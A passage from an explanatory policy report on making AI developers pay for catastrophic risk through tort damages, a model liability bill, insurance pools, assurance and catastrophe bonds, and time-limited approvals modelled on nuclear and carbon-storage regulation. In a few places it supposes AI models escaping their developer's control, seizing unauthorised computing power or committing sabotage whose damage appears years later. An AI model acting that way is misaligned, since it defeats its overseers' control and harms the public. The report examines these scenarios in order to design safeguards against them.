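The last fraction adjusts for how closely the injury is related to the catastrophe. EP, the elasticity for this plaintiff's injury, is 1 if precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity over all compensable harms. Without this adjustment, a developer could escape most of the payment by suppressing small incidents without reducing the underlying danger.

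The method depends on small harms being much more common than catastrophes. In Weil's account, 1,000 warning incidents for every catastrophe would let courts charge for a disaster 1,000 times larger than the most a developer can insure against, but with ten incidents, the disaster could be only ten times larger. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he put the limit of current insurance policies at about $10 billion. With 100 warnings per catastrophe, as in the example, a developer that could pay $10 billion would face the full expected cost of a $1 trillion disaster, but only a tenth of the cost of a $10 trillion one. Weil accepts that if warnings turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release instead.

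American courts could not simply start making such awards. According to Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and no precedent bases them on a risk that never materialised. He thinks legislation is the more likely route to such awards.

The Constitution also limits the ratio of punitive damages to compensation. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be acceptable, and the ratio in the drug trial is 100 to 1. At 9 to 1, the patients would receive $9 billion in punitive damages, and the developer's expected payment would cover only 9% of the catastrophic risk. But in 1993 the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. In 2007, however, it explained that potential harm here means harm to the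 plaintiff, and a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people. A legislature could instead make developers pay a civil penalty to the state, although the Constitution prohibits excessive fines too.

### Whose probability sets the award

The award depends on the same probability that the developer and its critics already dispute. If the jury believes the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the $100 billion award falls to $1 billion.

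Weil expects each side to bring experts to estimate how risky the model would have seemed to a reasonable person who knew what the developer knew, or should have known, when it trained or released the model. For each route to catastrophe, evaluators could multiply the chance that the model is capable of it by the chance that a capable model would take it. If those chances are 5% and 2%, the risk from that route is 1 in 1,000. Adding up the risks from each route gives a minimum for the total, because the evaluators may have missed some routes.

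Weil thinks juries do not have to be precise as long as they are not consistently biased, because developers respond to the average award they expect. That holds only if the developer can pay even the high awards. Suppose half of all juries would award $20 billion and half $180 billion. The average is $100 billion, but a developer with $100 billion would pay an average of only $60 billion.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed limiting juries' discretion with a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. A fixed formula would increase the damages with each item an incident involved. Weil replied that many of the items are matters of degree and that giving them equal weight is arbitrary. A checklist would still make awards easier to predict, and he would welcome a better formula.

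A court could avoid the argument between experts by using the estimates that the developer filed before release, but this would reward developers for filing a low probability of catastrophe. The expected payment in the example is the filed probability multiplied by $10 trillion, so a developer that filed zero would pay nothing. A developer would also gain by exaggerating the chance of the smaller harm, because the award is divided by that chance, so filing 20% instead of 10% would halve it. A regulator could discourage the exaggeration with a proper scoring rule, since smaller harms are common enough to score, but it could not use one to discourage low estimates of the catastrophe, which is too rare.

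The filed estimate would work better as a minimum, so that plaintiffs could seek a higher award by showing that the developer's own evidence supported a higher figure. Even so, a cautious developer that filed 1 in 100 would owe damages based on at least that number, while a competitor that filed 1 in a million would owe more than its own estimate implied only if somebody obtained its records and persuaded a jury.

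Weil answers the general complaint about uncertainty by arguing that safety rules require even more knowledge, because whoever writes them must know both how large a risk is and what to do about it. He concedes that a developer that dismisses the risk will not fear damages it never expects to pay, which is one reason he would require insurance.

### Negligence and abnormally dangerous activities

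Negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States now. A plaintiff must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Courts treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to Lawfare. Following those standards is not always enough to avoid liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat's owner liable for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo.

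Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm it caused, even if it was careful. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. Blasting with dynamite is the standard example.

Weil thinks training and releasing advanced AI belongs in this category. He points out that after a car accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a developer that ran all the usual tests might escape liability for releasing a model that nobody knew how to make safe. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find the release itself negligent. In 2014, for instance, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

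Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would treat AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity. Courts have generally refused to apply that doctrine to companies that sell dangerous products, such as guns, rather than use them. Under an influential summary of American tort law, an activity in common use cannot qualify, and powerful models are spreading quickly.

Other critics find the comparison with dynamite weak because everyone agrees that explosives are dangerous, while experts still disagree about catastrophic risk from AI. But the doctrine requires only that an activity be uncommon and remain highly risky after reasonable care. A developer that admits it cannot rule out catastrophe concedes that some risk remains, but the size of that risk is still in dispute.

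Negligence may also work better for a company close to bankruptcy, because the company can avoid paying damages by taking care. If courts accepted the advanced programme in the first table as reasonable, the developer would choose it, since $50 million is less than the $60 million total for the basic one. But the comprehensive programme is best for society, and a court that weighed costs against harm would require it. The developer would then do better to keep the basic programme and risk losing in court. Negligence therefore reduces the judgment-proof problem without solving it, and Ramakrishnan accepts that the problem remains severe.

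### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

A legislature can impose strict liability without waiting for the courts. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* as a template for American states. The act would declare the training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous and make their developers liable regardless of fault.

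The bill applies when a model causes at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. The bill covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations in a training run and control a general-purpose model capable of harm on this scale. Legislators can change the 10²⁶ figure.

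Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by arguing that it had been careful, or that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. It could still argue that its model did not cause the harm, or that its contribution was too remote. A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, would be liable for five years, but only for reasonably foreseeable harm. Businesses and people who only use a model would be exempt from this liability, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost on to them.

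Victims could collect the full amount from any developer that contributed to the model, and that developer could then recover a share from the others. This makes more money available, but Weil estimates that such sharing raises the largest harm that could be compensated by less than a factor of ten. The bill does not require insurance or provide for punitive damages for risks that did not materialise. A drug trial like the one Weil describes could meet the bill's injury threshold if it seriously injured 1,000 patients, but the developer would owe them nothing extra for the catastrophe it had risked. A developer whose model almost killed thousands but hurt nobody would not be liable under the bill.

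Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause but receive only part of the benefits. They might then withhold useful abilities, such as finding security flaws that defenders need to fix. The bill's high thresholds weaken this objection but don't remove it. A medical chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could contribute to 100 deaths in a year while saving many more lives, and its developer would still have to pay for the deaths.

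The bill's political prospects look poor. The European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, with similar thresholds but nearly the opposite effect. It would protect a developer from liability for catastrophic harm if the developer had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly, so one that was merely careless could qualify.

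### Reasons not to look for danger

The prospect of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating their own models. If a developer documents a danger, a plaintiff may later use the document to prove that the model caused an injury and that the company knew of the risk, which could lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for AI because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks. Rane likewise argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the people best placed to foresee harm from AI currently have the least incentive to look for it.

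Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that thorough records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to liability. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed this for nuclear operators. Records help a developer most under negligence, where it can use them to prove it took care. Under strict liability, proof of care is no defence, but evidence in them that the model caused the harm still helps the plaintiff.

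Liability can also make a company that is already in trouble more reckless. If a developer expects to lose a ruinous lawsuit, it may rush out a risky model to try to earn enough to survive, since it has little left to lose.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that harm someone and have failed to investigate, disclose the incident or hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired such evaluators could be personally liable. Ramakrishnan doubts that these measures would fully counteract the incentive to stay ignorant, and wants regulators or independent experts to have the power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

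### Proving what caused the harm

A plaintiff who proves that a developer skipped a safety test must normally also prove that the test would have prevented the injury. Weil thinks this may be hard to prove because nobody can trace a model's behaviour through its inner workings. Ramakrishnan answers that courts relax the requirement when it would defeat a whole class of reasonable claims, as they did for people whose cancer was caused by asbestos. In 1998 a federal appeals court held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it.

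Under strict liability, victims don't have to connect their injury to a careless act, but they must still connect it to a particular model. That is easier when the developer runs the model on its own computers and keeps logs. If an attacker downloads the weights and runs the model privately, there may be no record. A developer worried about lawsuits could therefore have a reason to release the weights, even though that is riskier.

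### Choosing what triggers a penalty

Weil's scheme requires an injured person who can sue. Anthropic's eleven-month failure to run its biological-weapons filters on contractors' traffic had no known victim, so it would not have led to an award of damages. A legislature that wanted to act on such failures would need a rule that does not depend on an injured person suing. The ratings in the last column are matters of judgment.

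| Trigger | Who can prove it | How soon | Chance of punishing a careful developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | Victims or a state attorney general, if they can trace it to the model | After the harm, and often after years in court | High under strict liability; lower under negligence, though hindsight can mislead a jury |
| Near miss | Anyone it injured; otherwise a regulator with access to incident records | Weeks or months after the event, if someone detects it | Moderate, because careful developers also have near misses and detect more of them |
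| Breached assumption | The developer, or an outside evaluator with access to its systems | Days to months, if someone checks | Low if the developer could easily have monitored the assumption; otherwise moderate |
| Missed forecast | Anyone, if the forecast and the result are public | On the date the forecast specifies | High for a single miss; lower for a long run of them |
| False statement | A regulator, an attorney general or, in some cases, investors | As soon as the developer publishes it, if they can get the evidence | Low if the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith |

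A breached assumption could also change who has to prove what in a later lawsuit. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model plainly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user's suicide, the plaintiff should be able to reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it was careful.

Legislatures could apply the stronger version to safety cases. If a developer told a regulator that a filter was running when it was not, and someone then suffered a harm the filter should have blocked, the developer would have to show that it had made reasonable checks. It could show the jury its monitoring records, but it would have none if it had avoided checking the filter.

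## Insurance, bonds and public pricing of the risk

An insurer that covers a developer's liability loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it has a reason to make its own estimate. Suppose a developer wants $2 billion of cover against a catastrophe and puts the annual chance at 1 in 10,000, while a critic puts it at 1 in 1,000. The expected claim is $200,000 a year on the developer's figure and $2 million on the critic's. If the insurer settles on 1 in 2,000 and charges three times the expected claim to allow for its costs, capital and doubts about the estimate, the developer pays $3 million a year without waiting to find out who is right.

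A premium gives the developer a financial reason to produce evidence of safety. If an outside test led the insurer to halve its estimate of the risk, and a $3 million annual premium fell in proportion, the developer would save $1.5 million a year. Outsiders can't infer the insurer's estimate from the premium alone, because $3 million could reflect a risk of 1 in 1,000 or a lower risk with a larger markup.

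Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that the developers that most underestimate the risk are likely to be the most successful, because doubts slow the others down. Compulsory insurance makes even developers that underestimate the risk pay a premium. Insurers can underestimate the risk too, and the one offering the lowest price may be the one that underestimates it most.

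### What an insurer needs

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions for insuring a risk. Three of them are the hardest for catastrophic AI risk to meet: insurers must be able to assess how likely and how large a loss is, the possible loss must have an upper limit, and losses must be largely independent of each other.

Insurers can sometimes assess the risk of a rare event without a long record, provided they have thought of the event. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares several cases. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through Covid-19 fairly well, while business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Before September 2001, American commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge, and the attacks that month cost insurers $32.5 billion. An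 insurer could therefore try to price the risk of a cyberattack by an AI model, but not the risk of a kind of harm that nobody has described.

An insurer can limit its loss by capping the payout, but the premium then reflects only part of the harm. If a catastrophe would cost $200 billion, a developer with a $2 billion policy pays a premium based on only 1% of that cost.

Independence matters because insurers rely on only a few customers claiming at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, each with a 1% chance each year of a $1 billion loss. It expects to pay $1 billion a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of paying more than $4 billion in a year is about 1 in 300. If all the companies use the same AI model and its failure would hit them all, the insurer has a 1 in 100 chance of owing $100 billion. The expected payout is still $1 billion a year, but few insurers could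 survive a $100 billion loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants in the 1950s without affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which combines private insurance, payments from the whole industry and a cap on liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts for one accident.

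| Source of money | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | A pool of insurers | $500 million per site |
| Payments after an accident | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5% | The same owners | About $750 million |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

After a severe release of radiation, the operator must give up most of its legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. Every reactor owner helps pay for a large accident at any plant, so each has a reason to care how the others run theirs. But no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years.

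No accident has used up the private layer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident and that their staff advanced living expenses to evacuated families. The average annual premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. If insurers had no other costs and every claim used the full $500 million, that premium would cover one accident in about 450 years of operation.

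Some evidence suggests that insurers judged the risk of reactor accidents better than the government did. Trout (2025) cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums a rate of about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years. The main government study had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. Some of the fiftyfold gap may have been markup, which analysts cannot easily separate from the insurers' estimate of the risk. Even so, the insurers had money at stake and did not adopt the government's lower estimate.

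It is harder to show that insurers made plants safer. Their engineers inspect each site and can add a surcharge to its premium. These surcharges correlate with the regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry keeps mostly private. This suggests that insurers can tell well-run plants from badly run ones, but it isn't evidence that the surcharges changed how operators ran them.

Insurance had its clearest influence through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The nuclear operators' mutual requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout recounts that when one utility didn't heed the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the regulator, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs. The institute's power also came from pressure by other operators and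 the threat of government action, so insurance explains only part of its influence.

### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics of the Act object that its cap lets operators avoid paying for the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. For a similar accident in the United States, the cap would be $47.8 billion.

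Economists disagree widely about what this protection is worth. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) extrapolated from the premiums for limited cover to estimate a subsidy of $22 million per reactor per year after Congress raised the cap in 1988. The economist Anthony Heyes later helped correct an error that had inflated this estimate about tenfold. Writing for the Cato Institute, Heyes (2002) nevertheless called both the original and corrected estimates unreliable, because they assumed that somebody at the insurance company knew the true risk.

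The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* used engineering studies instead and estimated about $600,000, which would add well under 1% to the cost of nuclear electricity. That figure is hard to reconcile with the catastrophe the paper describes, which would cause $500 billion in damage three times in 100 million years, an average of only $15,000 a year. Either other accidents account for the rest or the calculation is wrong.

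A cap can also make operators less careful, though Heyes found little or no hard evidence on whether this one did. Even with a cap, an operator that has an accident loses its plant and its reputation. Trout defends a high cap for AI by arguing that a company's liability is already limited to its assets. A cap well above those assets, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, would make more money available than unlimited liability would if the company could not pay.

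Europe's nuclear liability arrangements are smaller. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the Paris Convention, which requires at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together. The paper warns that copying this scheme for AI could lead to disputes over what counts as an AI incident. A release of radiation is easier to recognise and to trace to one plant.

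### When insurers act as regulators

Insurance can also make a company careless, because somebody else will pay for its mistakes. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, concludes that insurers' efforts to prevent losses are most likely to outweigh this effect for catastrophes that mainly hurt outsiders, where a company's own customers put little pressure on it to be careful. It also helps if the insurer has a few large clients that it can afford to inspect, and if the law makes clear who is liable. Where the law is unclear, an insurer may find it cheaper to hire lawyers than to prevent harm.

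Harms that take decades to appear are especially difficult to manage through insurance. By the time asbestos victims sued, some of the companies responsible no longer existed, and insurers could not correct decades-old behaviour by raising premiums. Sabotage by an AI model would present the same problem if the damage occurred years later.

Cyber insurance is the usual counterexample. In its *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), the research institute FDD told the US Treasury that after two decades the market collects over $14 billion in premiums but has persistent gaps in cover and volatile prices. Cyber insurers have mostly made money, so they seem to price the total risk adequately. But they are much worse at telling which customer is safer, which is what an AI regulator would need from them. Trout replies that even a crude premium based on a developer's size would discourage reckless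 expansion, and that insurers can refuse cover to companies without certain safeguards. But a premium based on size would not test a developer's claim to be safer than its competitors.

He recommends requiring only the few most advanced developers to insure, and only against named catastrophes, but with cover of about $2 billion or more. They could not use an insurer they own outright, because paying premiums to themselves would bring in no outside judgment. He found that a few insurers might cover up to a few hundred million dollars for 6–10% of the limit each year, so $300 million of cover would cost $18–30 million a year. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make insurers create a pool if the developers did not. A mutual would have access to the developers' own experts, but it would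 also belong to the companies whose claims it was judging.

### What insurers cover now

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. They found that some insurers now openly cover ordinary failures. Since 2018, for instance, Munich Re has insured against "model drift", in which a model's performance worsens as the world changes. Other insurers cover false statements by chatbots or the response to a deepfake. The count of covered threats is an upper limit, because the researchers relied on marketing descriptions and did not see the contracts.

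Many older policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. Trout and colleagues think most of the risk from AI agents sits in such "silent" cover, which insurers have not priced. This could lead to disputes over claims, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Insurers are responding by adding exclusions (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). In October the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

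Insurance policies that don't mention AI risks, or that exclude them, put no price on a developer's safety claim. An insurer's refusal to cover a risk is weak evidence that the claim is false, because an insurer may refuse a risk of 1 in a million if it can't distinguish it from a risk of 1 in 100. Trout and colleagues, who include staff of insurers and AI developers, think insurers could offer policies covering businesses' AI agents for billions of dollars by 2030 if they share data and standards. They expect the most extreme risks to need a mutual insurer owned by developers, government support or other special arrangements.

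### Government as the insurer of last resort

A government can charge for a risk that no private insurer would accept. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on the estimated chance and cost of disaster. If a run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the fee would be $100 million. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the fee would be $1 billion.

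The nuclear programme once charged operators for government cover, but it set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed number, so an operator could not reduce it by running the plant more carefully. Trout would instead base fees on a regular survey of experts, including the developers, and use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to reward honest answers.

Each expert gives an estimate and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more for an answer that proves more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of experts put the risk above 1 in 1,000, but the group had predicted that 15% would. The usual formula gives that answer a score of ln(0.30/0.15), or about 0.69. The other 70% gave the lower answer, but the group had predicted that 85% would, so it scores about −0.19. If most others answer honestly, an expert can expect to earn the most by answering honestly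 too.

A developer would still have a reason to understate the risk from its own models, because it would gain from a low fee. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's survey answer when setting that developer's fee, but the developer could still exaggerate the risk from its competitors' models. He would also make independent experts a large majority of those surveyed and fine anyone who colluded. Even honest experts could share the same mistake, and the official fee would then reflect it.

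One advantage of this fee over damages and private insurance is that it can deter a developer even when the promised cover is worthless. Trout acknowledges that a government could not compensate anyone after an existential catastrophe, but it would already have collected the fee. The fee is therefore closer to a tax on risk than to insurance.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

The radioactive car bomb scenario in Atlanta came from the US terrorism insurance programme, which Congress created after September 2001 to share the cost of extreme attacks with insurers. Since 2017 the Treasury has required all but the smallest relevant insurers to answer one such "data call" a year. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes doing the same for AI.

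In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers receive the exact coordinates and calculate how much they and the government would each pay. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government $4–7 million a year. Another modelled attack, on nuclear plants, would cause losses of more than $240 billion.

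Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI disasters could be far larger and could trigger one another. They answer that insurers already know how to estimate the damage from a cyberattack or an epidemic, whatever caused it, and that people also thought terrorism uninsurable in 2001. The recovery of the terrorism insurance market is weaker evidence than it seems, because the government still bears most of the extreme losses.

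The data call covers how much a given attack would cost, not how likely it is, so the responses would not test a developer's claim that catastrophe is improbable. They could correct a claim that the damage would be small, and they would give a regulator a figure to multiply by a disputed probability. To price the risk, the Treasury would also have to ask for likelihoods, as the earlier paper on "dark speculation" proposed.

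### Assurance bonds

In *A Flexible Assurance Bonding System for Improved Environmental Management* (1990), the ecological economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed making companies pay for uncertainty about the harm they might cause. A company deposits enough money to cover the worst harm its project could plausibly cause. It gets the money back, with some interest, as it shows that the harm has not happened or would be smaller than feared. If harm occurs, the deposit pays for it. The company has to produce the evidence, and victims can be compensated without finding a defendant who can still pay.

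Here is an invented schedule for an AI model whose worst plausible harm a regulator puts at $2 billion.

| Time | Evidence required | Money returned | Deposit left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | None | None | $2 billion |
| 6 months | Outside audit confirms that filters ran on at least 99% of traffic | $500 million | $1.5 billion |
| 1 year | Evaluators rule out a suspected dangerous ability | $700 million | $800 million |
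| 2 years | Developer retires the model and accounts for every copy | $600 million | $200 million |
| 5 years | Search finds no hidden weaknesses in code the model wrote | $200 million | None |

Suppose the developer could earn 4 percentage points a year more by investing the money elsewhere. The deposit would then cost it $126 million over five years on this schedule, or $400 million if the developer produced no evidence until the end. It can therefore save up to $274 million by resolving the doubts on time. A developer that sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of forfeiting the whole deposit expects to lose only $2 million from forfeiture, so most of the pressure on it comes from the delay in getting the deposit back.

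That pressure exists even if the parties disagree about the probability of catastrophe, but they must still agree on the worst plausible harm. For the most extreme AI risks, no company could deposit enough. Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy raised other objections in *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (1993). Small companies may not be able to tie up the money, and a government that holds a deposit has a reason to find excuses to keep it.

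US coal companies must post a deposit of this kind, called a bond, before they dig. Regulators can return up to 60% after the company has refilled and reshaped the land, more once plants are growing, and the rest only after several further years. But a bond can be too small to cover the clean-up. When the owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992, the state held less than $10 million, and the clean-up has cost more than $150 million. Officials had planned for reshaping the site but not for years of treating acidic water contaminated with metals.

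The total value of all bonds can hide such gaps. In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office found that 52 hardrock mining operations on federal land had $61 million less in guarantees than they needed. The land agency had reported a shortfall of $28 million because it had offset part of the gap with surplus money at other mines, even though it could not legally move that money.

Some states also let large coal companies promise to pay for mine cleanup on the strength of their own finances, without setting money aside. Alpha Natural Resources had $411 million of these promises in Wyoming when it went bankrupt in 2015, and the state settled for a priority claim of up to $61 million while the company reorganised. A regulator that accepted an AI developer's own promise to pay would run the same risk, because the promise loses its value when the company fails.

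US landfill owners must guarantee money to close a site and, normally, to care for it for 30 years afterwards. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general warned that the money might not last as long as the site needs care, because waste can still leak after 30 years. Similarly, an AI regulator should return a developer's deposit only when the developer has produced the evidence for its safety claim, rather than on a set date.

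### Catastrophe bonds and prediction markets

Investors can supply the deposit in the developer's place. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them a high annual return. If a disaster specified in the bond happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money.

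The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% of the fund a year. Investors would want that 2% plus four to six times that amount for bearing an uncertain risk, for a total of 10–14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of about $350–500 million. Developers with better independent safety ratings would pay less.

The disaster that triggers a bond's payout is difficult to define. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. A measurable trigger, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of computing power, is faster but may not match the harm. The bond could also pay out when losses across the industry pass a limit, but then a careful developer's bond might pay for a careless developer's accident. Investors have a further reason to hesitate to buy these bonds, because an AI disaster would probably also reduce the value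 of their technology shares.

Prediction markets would put a public price on the risk but would not cover any damage. A contract might pay $1 if AI causes a specified catastrophe within ten years, so a price of 2 cents would suggest a 2% chance. But the price can stay too high, because anyone betting against the catastrophe must tie up 98 cents for ten years to earn 2 cents, less than a savings account would normally pay.

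Market prices would understate the risk of the worst catastrophes. Suppose a trader believes a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, but expects to collect and spend the winnings after only half of such catastrophes. The trader would pay at most 5 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens. If the contract is about human extinction, the trader should pay nothing, whatever the risk. An investor selling protection against extinction through a catastrophe bond would accept almost any fee, because nobody could ever claim. In both markets, the price would be close to zero even if extinction were likely. Prices are more informative for smaller events, such as a model escaping its developer's control without causing mass deaths, because the winners could still collect.

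## Permission that must be renewed as evidence comes in

A regulator that cannot quantify a catastrophic risk can still limit how long it relies on a developer's estimate. It approves a model for a stated period and stated uses, and lists in advance what people should observe in that time if the estimate is sound. When the period ends, the developer has to show that those things happened. If it can't, the regulator narrows the permission or lets it lapse.

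Short permission terms reduce the risk to the public when a developer's estimate is wrong. Suppose a developer claims a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, the true figure is 1 in 1,000, and a review would expose the error. If the first review comes after five years, the public faces about a 1 in 200 chance of catastrophe before anyone corrects the estimate. If it comes after six months, the chance is about 1 in 2,000.

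The approach also requires the regulator to be able to reverse an approval. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. For an open release, the regulator would need all of its evidence before the release.

### A nuclear waste site approved for 10,000 years

The US Department of Energy buries plutonium-contaminated waste from weapons production at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, in a salt bed about 650 metres under New Mexico. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires that, over the 10,000 years after disposal, releases have less than a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding a set limit and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding ten times that limit. The EPA acknowledges in its rule that such a claim cannot be proved "in the ordinary sense of the word", so the department must instead establish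 a "reasonable expectation" that the site will comply.

The EPA certified the plant in 1998, and the first waste arrived in 1999. Every five years since then, the department has had to document that the site still complies. The EPA can also modify, suspend or revoke the certificate between renewals.

The department monitors ten quantities relevant to its model of the site, such as how the salt deforms and how many wells companies drill in the region. Drilling matters because waste is most likely to escape if someone accidentally drills into it centuries from now. An oil boom roughly doubled the observed drilling rate between the first application and the one in 2019. When the department recalculated with the higher rate, the predicted releases stayed within the limits, and the EPA renewed the certificate in 2022. The review made the department replace an outdated input, although nobody had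 tested the 10,000-year claim.

On 14 February 2014, a drum of radioactive waste burst underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed it with nitrate salts and an organic cat litter, which reacted and overheated. More than 20 workers tested positive for low-level contamination, and a small amount of plutonium and americium escaped through the ventilation system. The EPA estimated that the possible dose to the public was well below its annual limit. The plant received no waste shipments for just over three years, and the Department of Energy agreed to a settlement with New Mexico worth more than $70 million.

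The release was weak evidence about the next 10,000 years, because the certified estimate concerned the sealed site and the drum failed while the site was still open, but it was much better evidence about the operator. The plant relied on Los Alamos to keep incompatible materials out of the drums, and Los Alamos had packed hundreds of drums similarly to the one that failed. The five-yearly review had missed this because it dealt mainly with geology and long-term containment. The department filed its next renewal application a month after the accident, and the EPA did not approve it until July 2017. A regulator therefore needs power to act on events as they happen, and must watch the suppliers and routine procedures assumed to be reliable in the main safety argument.

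### Carbon storage and the duty to match the model

Companies that store carbon dioxide underground also make claims about periods far longer than the companies themselves are likely to last. Under the European Union's Directive 2009/31/EC, the operator of a storage site stays responsible for it after closure. The national government takes over only when all available evidence indicates that the gas will remain completely and permanently contained. The operator must show at least that the gas has behaved as the model predicted, that there is no detectable leak, and that the site is becoming more stable. At least 20 years must normally pass before the transfer, but the authority can accept a shorter period if the evidence convinces it.

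The authority reviews each permit after five years and then every ten, and also whenever it learns of a leak or a significant irregularity. The operator must provide financial security before injection begins, much like an assurance bond. Before the handover, it must also pay at least the expected cost of 30 years of monitoring. After the handover, the government can still recover later costs from an operator that was negligent, hid relevant information or supplied deficient data, but an operator that investigated properly and was still wrong can be free of the liability.

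The directive was adopted in 2009, so no operator has yet completed a 20-year wait under it, and nobody knows how strictly governments will judge the match. Norway's Snøhvit field, which began storing gas in 2008, shows why the comparison is useful. Pressure there rose faster than the operator had expected, and in 2011 the operator moved the injection to another rock formation, before anyone had detected a leak.

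AI developers could adopt the same test by publishing what they expect monitoring to find and comparing it with the results. The analogy is weaker for long-term predictions. Carbon dioxide moves through rock slowly and according to known physics, so 20 years of agreement with a model supports predictions about the next 20. But a language model may be obsolete within a year, and its successor may behave differently.

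### Drugs approved on early evidence

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let some drugs for serious conditions onto the market before anyone has shown that they help patients live longer or better. Under accelerated approval, the maker shows an effect on a surrogate, a measurement, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict the benefit. The maker must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails.

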